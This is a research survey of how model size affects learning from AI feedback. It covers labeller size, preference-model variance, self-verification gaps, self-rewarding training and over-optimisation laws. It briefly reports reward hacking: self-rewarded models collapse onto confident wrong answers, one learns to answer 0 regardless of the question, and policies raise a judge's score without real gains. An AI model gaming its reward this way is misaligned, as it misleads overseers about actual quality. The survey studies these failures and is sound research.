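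The evidence is strong for the models tested, because GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the training preferences and to judge the final answers, which should have favoured preference training. However, GPT-4 may also prefer answers written in its own style, which would favour imitation. Each training pair also compared an answer from the teacher with one from the policy. When GPT-4 was both teacher and labeller, it probably chose its own answer nearly every time, so its labels would have added little information beyond the demonstrations.

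The criticism applies in part to Lee and colleagues. Their baseline for summaries was trained on summaries written by Reddit users, and these demonstrations were weak: raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to them 79% of the time. Fine-tuning on PaLM 2 Large's own summaries might therefore have produced part of the 71% win rate over the baseline. The criticism doesn't affect the comparison between human and AI labels, because both policies started from the same baseline. It also doesn't affect the result for direct scoring in helpful dialogue, where the starting policy was its own judge and had no better answers to imitate. Developers of the most capable models are in a similar position, because they have no stronger model to copy.

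Sharma and colleagues also found that the base model mattered far more than the responses it learned from. They trained two 7B models, Llama and Mistral, on GPT-4's preferences between responses from each model's fine-tuned version.

| Policy | Trained on Llama's responses | Trained on Mistral's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the source of the responses shifted the win rate by 2.6 points, while changing the policy shifted it by 23.5. These are final scores, so they include any lead Mistral already had, but Llama 7B also gained the least from GPT-4's feedback. Evidently, two policies of the same size can gain very different amounts from the same labels.

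A small amount of feedback can look effective when the starting policy is weak. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) trained a 0.6B policy with DPO on 89 pairs labelled by a language model. The trained policy won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4. The original policy often repeated itself, which was the fault the judges mentioned most, and training removed this repetition.

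### Small labellers trained on human labels

Lee and colleagues' labellers were not specially trained to label. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained each labeller on part of Anthropic's human comparisons and then used it to label the rest. Their smallest labeller, OPT-125M, has 125 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the smallest policy they trained.

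Tao and Li found that labels from a 125M-parameter model worked about as well as the original human labels, and sometimes better, for training policies with 1.3B to 13B parameters. They measured this with a separate preference model that served as the gold standard. When GPT-4 compared policies trained on the model's labels with policies trained on human labels, using 100 prompts, the win rate was close to 50% for each of five policy models. Tao and Li then kept the policy at 1.3B and varied the labeller. Trained labellers with 125M, 1.3B and 8B parameters gave nearly the same results, and the 125M labeller sometimes did better than GPT-4 working from a prompt alone.

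This suggests that a labeller's size matters less once it has been trained for the task. A large untrained labeller must infer people's preferences from a prompt, while a small one can be trained on examples of them. However, a small trained labeller is effectively an ordinary preference model, so Tao and Li's method still needs human labels. The policy in the size comparison was also small and dated, so it may have been unable to use the finer distinctions in the 8B model's labels.

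Tao and Li found that when the small labeller disagreed with a person, it had chosen the better response nearly half the time. A model trained on human labels can improve on them because, as with Anthropic's preference models, learning from many people probably averages out some of their individual mistakes.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, built on this by giving each pair a weight that depends on the labeller's confidence:

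weight = 2 × (sigmoid(score gap) − 0.5)

A pair with a score gap of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.10, a gap of 1 gets 0.46 and a gap of 3 gets 0.91. Near-ties therefore have less influence on training, much as they do with soft labels. The weighted method, with human labels for only 20% of the pairs, trained better policies than human labels for all of them. Training on only the most confident 30% of the small model's labels also beat training on the full set of human labels. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once and used another preference model to judge the results. Such a model may share a small labeller's bias toward clear-cut cases, so a test with human raters would be more convincing.

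When outcomes show which option was better, labels from even a very strong model can be a poor substitute for them. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) trained two 7B judges for Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, on the same 3,592 pairs from recorded games. One judge learned from the games' outcomes and the other from the choices of GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model. GPT-5.6-sol's choices matched the outcomes on 67.8% of all pairs but on only 48.9% of the "trap" pairs, which are meant to mislead. On new trap pairs, the judge trained on outcomes was right 61.0% of the time and the one trained on GPT-5.6-sol's choices 39.1%, well below chance. The judge trained on GPT-5.6-sol's choices also did worse on ordinary pairs, at 76.3% against 85.9%. Averaging over many labels removes random mistakes, but a judge still learns the mistakes its labeller makes consistently.

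### Accurate preference models that teach slowly

In Lee and colleagues' comparison of two prompts, the preference model trained on labels from the short prompt agreed with held-out human labels more often than the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt (77.9% versus 74.2%), but the policy trained with it was worse. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for building preference datasets, reports a similar result. An 8B preference model outscored the method's language-model judges on RewardBench 2, but policies fine-tuned on its scores were significantly worse in early experiments, so the method still uses the judges.

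Razin and colleagues proved that low variance in the scores can cause this, and their experiments show how large the effect can be. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open model, and the gold standard was a strong public preference model. They trained five preference models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. A sixth ranked responses exactly as the gold standard did, but with the gaps between scores compressed. The table shows the gold standard, the compressed version and two of the five trained models, with all scores on a common scale.

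| Source of the reward | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold standard, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold standard | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate preference models did. In the first couple of epochs, one preference model raised it faster than direct training on the gold standard. This advantage faded with longer training because the imperfect models' errors began to matter.

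After one epoch, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The negative correlation should not be taken as a general rule, because the calculation included very few preference models and one of them was designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

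Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public preference models. A 3B model scored highest on the RewardBench benchmark, with 90.9 points, while the only 8B model scored 74.5, so size did not predict accuracy among these models. No single preference model was best for every policy. A 2B model had the lowest benchmark score, 65.4, but its rewards had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it showed the largest increase in the reward they were trained on, but did not reach the highest true quality.

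Variance in the preference model's scores might explain the puzzle in Lee and colleagues' results. Written reasoning tends to make a labeller's probabilities more extreme, as it did in Constitutional AI, and this widens the gaps between the scores. Lee and colleagues did not measure the variance, so this is only a guess. GRPO would have cancelled a uniform difference in spread, but the simpler algorithm they used does not.

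### Larger preference models and larger policies

The experiments above mostly varied the labels. *Does RLHF Scale?*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, varied the sizes of the preference model and the policy. Its preference models learned from preference comparisons and from correctness labels for answers to maths and coding problems. The first experiment measured a 9B policy's average score on five tests of maths, science, coding and general knowledge, which was 50.7 before training.

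| Algorithm and responses per prompt | 9B preference model | 32B preference model | Advantage of the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 responses | 52.3 | 53.5 | 1.2 |
| GRPO, 4 responses | 52.0 | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| PPO, 16 responses | 53.0 | 53.6 | 0.6 |
| GRPO, 16 responses | 53.1 | 53.9 | 0.8 |

The larger preference model helped every time, but sampling 16 responses per prompt halved its advantage. A developer with spare computing power could therefore get much of the same benefit by sampling more responses. The gains were also considerably smaller than in best-of-N tests with the same preference models. The models were good at picking the best of several answers, but training transferred only part of that ability to the policy.

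Larger policies gained less. With a 32B preference model, the average improvement in mathematics, science and coding fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 points for a 200B one. Gains also shrank with policy size when the preference model had 200B parameters, so the decline can't be due only to the policy being larger than the preference model.

Some of the decline occurs because a larger policy starts with fewer errors to correct. The 9B policy started at an average of about 32% on the three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy's gain of 1.9 points would have removed the same share only if it had started at about 71%, which would have been exceptional in 2024. It seems more likely that the larger policy learned less from the same kind of reward. The researchers suspected that errors in the preference models were the cause.

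*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests a method for selecting training prompts and reports a positive trend with model size. Prompts chosen with a small model also gave a large model a clear lead over standard training. This result compares two methods at one size, so it doesn't rule out that standard RLHF helps large policies less. More data can also hurt. In the same experiments, performance fell noticeably when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, probably because good prompts were scarce.

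### Constitutional AI with models of about 8 billion parameters

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI with 52B models, and smaller groups have since tried it on models that fit on a single machine. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) applied the method to Llama 3 8B. The supervised stage used about 10,000 conversations in which the model had rewritten its own answers. GPT-4o then labelled pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, and DPO on 5,000 of these pairs produced the final model.

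The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%. The score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by a full point. The policy also began to end some answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day.

Zhang concluded that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models. The experiment gives little support for this, because it didn't test a larger model and the preference labels came from GPT-4o. Zhang traced the repetition to the supervised stage, where the model learned to copy the strings of emojis that ended many of the rewritten answers. A larger model might have written cleaner revisions or been less likely to copy the emojis, but removing the emojis from the data might have been enough to stop the repetition.

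Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-criticism without any training. They took four models with 7B to 9B parameters and suppressed their refusals through abliteration, which removes a single direction from a model's internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The rewritten answers from the two Llama-based models were much less harmful. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify harmful answers, and some of their critiques suggested ways to make those answers more effective.

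The models were close in size, so the family a model came from mattered more than its parameter count. The abliteration may be partly responsible, since it damaged some models more than others. Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgments fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while Llama's barely changed. But Qwen2.5 did as well as before on multiple-choice questions about offensive content, at about 74%. Constitutional AI's labelling step also uses multiple-choice questions, so a small model that writes useless critiques could still be a usable labeller.

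## Self-training experiments: can a larger model learn more from its own verdicts?

In self-training, one model writes the answers and judges them, so a larger model is both a larger judge and a larger policy. The larger judge should be more accurate, but the larger policy makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to spot. Lee and colleagues' direct-scoring experiment showed, at a single model size, that a policy can gain from a judge identical to itself. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported the first systematic measurements across sizes.

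### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap measures how much a model's own checking could improve its answers. A model answers each question many times and scores every answer, and the researchers then reweight the answers according to the scores. In most of Song and colleagues' experiments, this meant discarding every answer below a threshold. The gap is

gap = accuracy of the reweighted answers − accuracy of all the answers

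This measure estimates, without any training, how much a policy would gain if it learned to reproduce the reweighted answers perfectly. The definition also covers reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which reweights the answers without discarding any.

The relative gap divides the gain by the room left for improvement:

relative gap = (reweighted accuracy − original accuracy) / (100% − original accuracy)

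Suppose checking raises a small model's accuracy from 40% to 55%. The gap is 15 points, and the relative gap, which is the share of errors removed, is 15/60, or 25%. If checking raises a large model's accuracy from 80% to 88%, the gap is only 8 points, but the relative gap is 8/20, or 40%. Whether larger models appear to learn more from their own verdicts can therefore depend on which measure a researcher reports.

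Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and then average the results, which gives a lot of weight to questions that a model already answers well. For example, if filtering raises accuracy on one question from 90% to 100% and leaves another at 10%, the average relative gap is 50%, but overall accuracy rises only from 50% to 55%, a tenth of the possible improvement.

### Results from 0.5B to 72B parameters

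Song and colleagues used base models, which had been trained on text but not as assistants. They tested 21 models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to each of 1,320 problems and judged every answer once. In the multiple-choice method, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the written methods, the model wrote a short justification, then gave either a score from 1 to 10 or a verdict of right or wrong. Song and colleagues also ran tournaments in which the model compared answers in pairs and kept the winners.

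The table shows the results for Qwen-1.5, the family with the most sizes.

| Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, written scores | Relative gap, written scores | Relative gap, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% | −1.6% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% | 15.8% |
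| 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% | −15.5% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% | −6.7% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% | 18.7% |

With written scores, the relative gap rose with size, except for a dip at 7B. The absolute gap stayed at around 2 points from 4B upwards, so the relative gap rose mostly because the larger models had fewer errors left. This trend does not depend on averaging question by question. Dividing the overall gain by the overall room for improvement gives 1.4% for the 1.8B model and 9.7% for the 72B model.

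Song and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable method of checking, the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, so every tenfold increase in compute would add the same number of percentage points. The Qwen-2 models don't fit this very well. Their relative gap was 1.6% at 0.5B, 10.0% at 1.5B, 13.7% at 7B and 14.3% at 72B, so the last tenfold increase in size added less than a point. With multiple-choice checking, the gap showed no steady trend, and filtering by the multiple-choice scores made the answers of the 14B and 32B models worse.

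Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, naming Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Their figures clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6 points from multiple-choice verdicts and Llama-2 7B up to 2.3, although both gained less than 1 point from written verdicts. Some small models may therefore contain useful information about their answers that they cannot express in a written verdict.

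Different ways of asking a model to judge its own answers also catch different mistakes. Qwen-2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from each of three methods alone, but 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. Written scores were lenient, most often 10 out of 10.

The trend with size is less reliable in models already trained to follow instructions. Song and colleagues did not find it in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 or the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5. It appeared in Llama-2's chat models, but there were only three of them. This inconsistency limits what the result implies for RLAIF, which usually starts from a fine-tuned model. Some developers also use self-improvement in their own fine-tuning, which may leave less room for improvement in a later round.

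### Judge size and policy size varied separately

In Kadavath and colleagues' self-evaluation tests, the answers changed along with the judge. Song and colleagues separated their effects by having one model judge another's answers, using several sizes of Llama-2 and Qwen-2. The gap grew with the size of the judge when the answers stayed the same, but it shrank as the model writing the answers grew and the judge stayed the same. Song and colleagues think it shrank because a larger model's errors are harder to detect.

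In self-training, these two effects oppose each other. This probably explains why the gap in points showed no clear trend with size. It also means a developer with a fixed policy has good reason to want a larger judge, even if enlarging both together brings no bigger gain. A judge smaller than the policy costs less to run, but Song and colleagues found that it did not always produce a positive gap.

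### Facts and puzzles

Checking helps only if a model can recognise a right answer that it does not reliably produce. Song and colleagues tested factual recall on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions with short factual answers. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of them correctly, and filtering by its own verdicts added at most 0.3 percentage points. No model of any size gained as much as 1 point. Their explanation is that a model that has not learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

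*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) did find a gap for facts, by controlling what the models had learned. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight models of 3B to 14B parameters on paraphrases of them. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. With more training, most could do both and the gap closed, sooner in the larger models. The gap reopened when training moved on to unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to state the old facts much faster than the ability to confirm them.

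The same pattern appeared in frontier models. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they showed it a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. In both the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families, the gap between recalling facts and checking them was wider in the smaller models, so a larger model may have less to gain from checking its own factual answers.

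Self-training, which Davidson and colleagues did not test, is a harder case. They supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas a self-judge has to reject mistakes that the same model assigned enough probability to generate. This may be part of the reason Song and colleagues measured almost no gap for facts. A self-judge could also reward outdated answers. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

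Sudoku is, in theory, much easier to check than to solve, yet most models gained nothing from checking their own solutions. On 288 four-by-four Sudokus, Song and colleagues found that filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8% and that of Llama-3.1 70B from 1.7% to 7.2%. Llama-3 70B got slightly worse, as did several smaller models. Checking a grid is easy for a computer program but may be hard for a language model, because it takes several steps of reasoning. Song and colleagues also suspect that pretraining data contains many more checked maths problems than checked Sudokus.

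### Training Gemma 3 on its own verdicts

The generation-verification gap only predicts what training might achieve. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, each on its own verdicts, and compared the results with training on correct labels. They used Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who lies.

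For each training puzzle, a model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. A solution counted as good if the share of "correct" verdicts reached a threshold, such as 60%, and as bad if the share of "incorrect" verdicts did. The researchers discarded the rest and trained the model with DPO on pairs of good and bad solutions. In a second version, the model criticised and revised its solutions for up to four rounds, and each pair consisted of a solution it had rejected and the revision it then accepted. The training puzzles had two or three people, while the test puzzles had two to eight.

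| Model | Before training | Own verdicts, best threshold | Own verdicts with revision | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 1B model improved only with a threshold of 80%. At the three lower thresholds, training reduced its accuracy to as little as 5.6%. A developer without an answer key would not have known which threshold to choose, so even the gain of 0.6 points is more than such a developer could expect.

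The 4B model gained 9.7 points, or 31% of its starting score. The 12B model gained 3.6 points, though this brought it close to the untrained 27B model. These gains were 14% of the room left for improvement for the 4B model and 7% for the 12B model, so the relative gain did not keep growing with size here.

The total improvement was greatest at 4B, but the 12B model had less to gain from any labels. Training on correct labels improved it by 6.1 points, compared with 15.6 for the 4B model. Without revision, training on the models' own verdicts produced 13% of the gain from correct labels at 1B, 62% at 4B and 59% at 12B. With revision, it produced none of that gain at 1B, 72% at 4B and 87% at 12B. The larger models therefore came closer to what training on these puzzles could achieve.

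Qi and colleagues say the 1B model failed partly because it rejected correct solutions. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the 1B model accepted 16 of the correct ones and the 4B model accepted 26. A judge that rejects most correct solutions leaves few good examples to train on. But overall, the 1B model's verdicts were right 51% of the time and the 4B model's 55%, and a sample of 100 is too small to show that either model did better than guessing. The difference was clearer after training, when the 4B model's verdicts were right 72% of the time and the 1B model's 57%.

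The 4B model was also better than the 1B model at revising solutions. In another sample of 100 solutions, one round of revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 right ones wrong. The 1B model introduced about as many mistakes as it removed.

Factors other than size also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B is larger than Gemma 3 4B, but it improved only from 17.3% to 19.4% when trained on its own verdicts, about a sixth of its gain with correct labels. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model's verdicts may become useful only once it can already solve about 30% of the puzzles. That would fit the results for both Qwen and Gemma 3 1B, but these are too few models to establish a threshold. The wording of the judging prompt also had a large effect. The accuracy of Gemma 3 27B's verdicts on these puzzles ranged from 68% to 90% across four prompts, and was lowest with a prompt written specifically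 for the puzzles.

The gains carried over to harder puzzles of the same kind. On puzzles with six to eight people, the 4B model improved from 10.3% to 17.5%, compared with 21.4% after training on correct labels. The gains were much smaller on other kinds of problem. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on its own verdicts about 20,000 general reasoning problems, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and from 84.5% to 87.4% on problems involving tables. It did not improve on GSM8K. Doubling the number of training examples brought little benefit and slightly lowered two scores. Qi and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with the 12B model, so they could not tell whether a larger model would generalise better.

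### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own responses over repeated rounds of training. They argued that human ability may limit a preference model trained on human choices, and that a frozen preference model cannot improve along with the policy. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them using a judging prompt, and is then trained with DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. The improved model writes and judges the responses for the next round.

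After three rounds of self-training, Llama 2 70B did better on AlpacaEval 2.0 than Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4. It also became a better judge, which suggested that each round could supply better labels for the next. But Yuan and colleagues tested only one model size, so they could not show whether self-training worked better for larger models.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of loop on three sizes of Llama 3. They first fine-tuned every model on 5,000 good answers and 1,871 examples of judging. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on Arena-Hard.

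| Model | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | Arena-Hard before | Arena-Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 13.0 | 38.9 |

The gain grew with size on both tests, both in points and as a share of the possible improvement remaining. This is stronger evidence that size helps than the gap measurements are, because it comes from actual training. But GPT-4o graded both tests and had also helped to select the judging examples, so its preferences could have influenced the training. Wang and colleagues also reported the best round of each run, which biases the final scores upward.

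Wang and colleagues found that the 8B model improved significantly more when it learned from the verdicts of AutoJ-13B, a model built for judging, than when it learned from its own. The 6B version of AutoJ worked about as well as self-judging.

A newer method shows a similar trend in fields without checkable answers, such as fiction. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training a policy on pairwise comparisons guided by rubrics. The trained policy beat its own starting version 54.6% of the time at 0.6B parameters and 75.2% at 14B. This win rate starts from 50% at every size, so a strong starting policy has as much room to improve as a weak one, whereas on a maths test it would have less.

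Self-rewarding has worked less well in mathematics. After four rounds, Wang and colleagues' 8B model had more than doubled its AlpacaEval win rate, but its GSM8K accuracy had risen only from 53.0% to 55.0%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier methods did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole response.

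### Why repeated rounds stall

Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, checking and training on Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B. On GSM8K, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, although Sun and colleagues' theory would allow part of it to remain. It fell about equally fast at every size, so larger models did not get more useful rounds out of their verdicts. With multiple-choice checking, tested on the 7B model, the gap was almost gone after one round. After one round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than the gap had predicted, but the excess came from learning to put their answers in the required format.

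The models' answers also became less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. During training, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the model gave its usual answers more reliably but lost some rare correct ones. Song and colleagues traced the loss to mistakes in checking. Variety did not fall when they trained the 7B model with correct labels, but it still fell when the 72B model did the checking, because the 7B model settled on wrong answers that the 72B model had marked correct.

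In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the 4B model's accuracy on the logic puzzles rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% over three rounds. When they used correct labels for the third round instead, accuracy rose to 52.6%, so the model had not reached its limit. It had stalled because it had little left to learn from its own verdicts. The probability of at least one right answer in 32 attempts stayed between 77% and 79% over the three rounds, so training had mainly made the model more likely to produce correct solutions it could already find, as the theory of sharpening predicts.

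Wang and colleagues found another cause in the training pairs themselves. Over four rounds with the 8B model, the difference in quality between preferred and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. The worst responses had improved along with the best. This weakens DPO, whose update for each pair has the form

update = β × (1 − sigmoid(margin)) × [gradient of log P(preferred) − gradient of log P(rejected)]

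The margin measures how far training has already separated the two responses. The gradient of a response's log-probability is the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly make the response more likely. If the two responses are nearly paraphrases, their gradients almost cancel and the model learns very little from the pair, even if the judge ranked them correctly. Razin and colleagues showed that low variance in a preference model's scores slows reinforcement learning in a similar way.

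Wang and colleagues restored the contrast by taking rejected responses from the original model when those scored lower. They also trained a temporary copy of the policy one step ahead and used its responses as the preferred ones when they scored higher. With this method, the 8B model reached a win rate of 27.9% on AlpacaEval after two rounds, compared with 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding after four. Both took about the same amount of computing, since each round of the new method trains two models. The improvement was smaller for the 70B model, from 35.6% to 38.7%, and the 3B model's win rate hardly changed. A wider contrast therefore seems to help only if the model's verdicts are already useful. It also makes the judge's task easier, since an improved model's response should usually beat the original's. It therefore does not help the judge choose between two good responses.

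### Majority-vote and confidence rewards

Some self-training methods replace the judging prompt with a reward for confidence or for matching the majority answer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used majority voting for arithmetic, where checking an answer is about as hard as working it out. A 3B model that practised on problems it had written itself improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, while a reward for correct formatting alone raised its score to 82.6%. Longer training often ends in collapse, because a wrong answer earns the full reward if every attempt agrees on it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3B model learned to answer 0 to science problems regardless of the question, even after working out the right answer in its reasoning. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), all three self-rewarding baselines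 collapsed on both maths datasets. Confidence rewards have the same weakness, as He and colleagues found. Training on more problems can make matters worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* cites a finding that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. Researchers have not settled when such rewards can replace correct labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) proposes checking whether the voting errors across a whole batch of problems push the policy in a shared direction.

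## Over-optimisation experiments with a simulated true preference

A policy can raise its judge's score without getting better at its task. To find when this starts, researchers need to know the true quality of responses throughout training, but paying people to rate that many would cost too much. In October 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a strong model in place of human raters. Many later studies of over-optimisation follow their design.

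### A strong model in place of people

The design has three steps:

1. A strong model, the gold standard, compares pairs of responses. The experiment treats its preferences as the truth.
2. Smaller judges learn to predict these comparisons.
3. A policy trains on one small judge's scores, or the judge picks the best of N responses. The gold standard then scores the results.

Gao and colleagues used a 6B-parameter preference model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained judges with 3M to 3B parameters on 90,000 of them. The policy had 1.2B parameters in most experiments. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and measured true reward in standard deviations of the gold standard's scores.

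One prompt was the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a 12M judge chose from 10 responses, it picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold standard scored at 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold standard scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an odd definition of a pothole, which the gold standard scored at 0.55. Results for a single prompt can therefore be erratic, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

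The design cannot detect errors in the gold standard itself. If the gold standard gives a higher score to something that people would dislike, a policy that learns to produce it counts as improved. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work.

### The two laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that true reward followed one formula for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

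best-of-N: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. With best-of-N, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). If a is 0.5 and a better judge lowers b from 0.125 to 0.10, the peak moves from d = 2 to d = 2.5, and the true reward there rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

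| | b = 0.125 | b = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2 | 2.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 6.25 |
| N at the peak | about 150 | about 1,400 |
| True reward at the peak | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| N at which the whole gain is gone | about 24 million | about 200 billion |

Lowering b by a fifth raises the peak by a quarter, but reaching the new peak takes nearly ten times as many samples. Most of that gain comes well before the peak, with the better judge already giving a reward of 0.6 at N = 150. Going past the peak does fairly little harm here, since choosing from 1,400 responses with the worse judge still gives 0.47.

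In reinforcement learning, the reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. With a again at 0.5, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the peak reward from 0.68 to 0.90. Because b appears in an exponent, a small improvement in the judge can let training go much further before the reward starts to fall.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot describe the very beginning of training.

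### What a larger judge changes

Both coefficients for best-of-N changed smoothly with the judge's size, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every judge, and only b fell as the judges grew. According to this fit, a larger judge did little to speed up early progress but made the policy's true reward peak later and higher.

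Gao and colleagues explain the coefficients by two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If a judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, some responses score highly only because of the noise. When true quality has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, a response that scores 1 point above the mean is on average only 0.75 points better than the mean. With only this kind of noise, true quality rises more slowly than the judge's score but never falls.

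A fall requires errors that grow as the policy moves away from the judge's training data. For example, a judge trained on data in which longer answers were usually better might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this second kind of error is mostly responsible for b, so they take the decrease in b as evidence that larger judges are more reliable on unfamiliar text.

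With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, larger judges generally improved faster as the data grew. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised true reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

The researchers also suspected that two judges with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data. They found weak evidence for this. If it held generally, a developer could choose a judge by its accuracy alone, but later experiments with judges that write out their reasoning found clear exceptions.

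### Larger policies and the same judge

Gao and colleagues' 6B policy gained less than their 1.2B one but did not over-optimise more, even though a larger policy might be expected to find a judge's errors faster. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold standard's was nearly the same. The results were similar with a 12M judge and a 3B judge. The 6B policy also moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps.

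Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Raychev and colleagues later got mixed results with four. Their 8B policy peaked early with a 4B reasoning judge, but with a 4B direct judge it peaked at about step 450 of 460 and ended near its best. An early peak in training steps doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' result, which concerns KL divergence, because one policy may move further from its starting point per step than another.

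### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality also falls under DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model whose score could rise at the same time. They trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of regularisation. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the dataset, and the resulting win rates replaced the gold standard's scores as the measure of quality.

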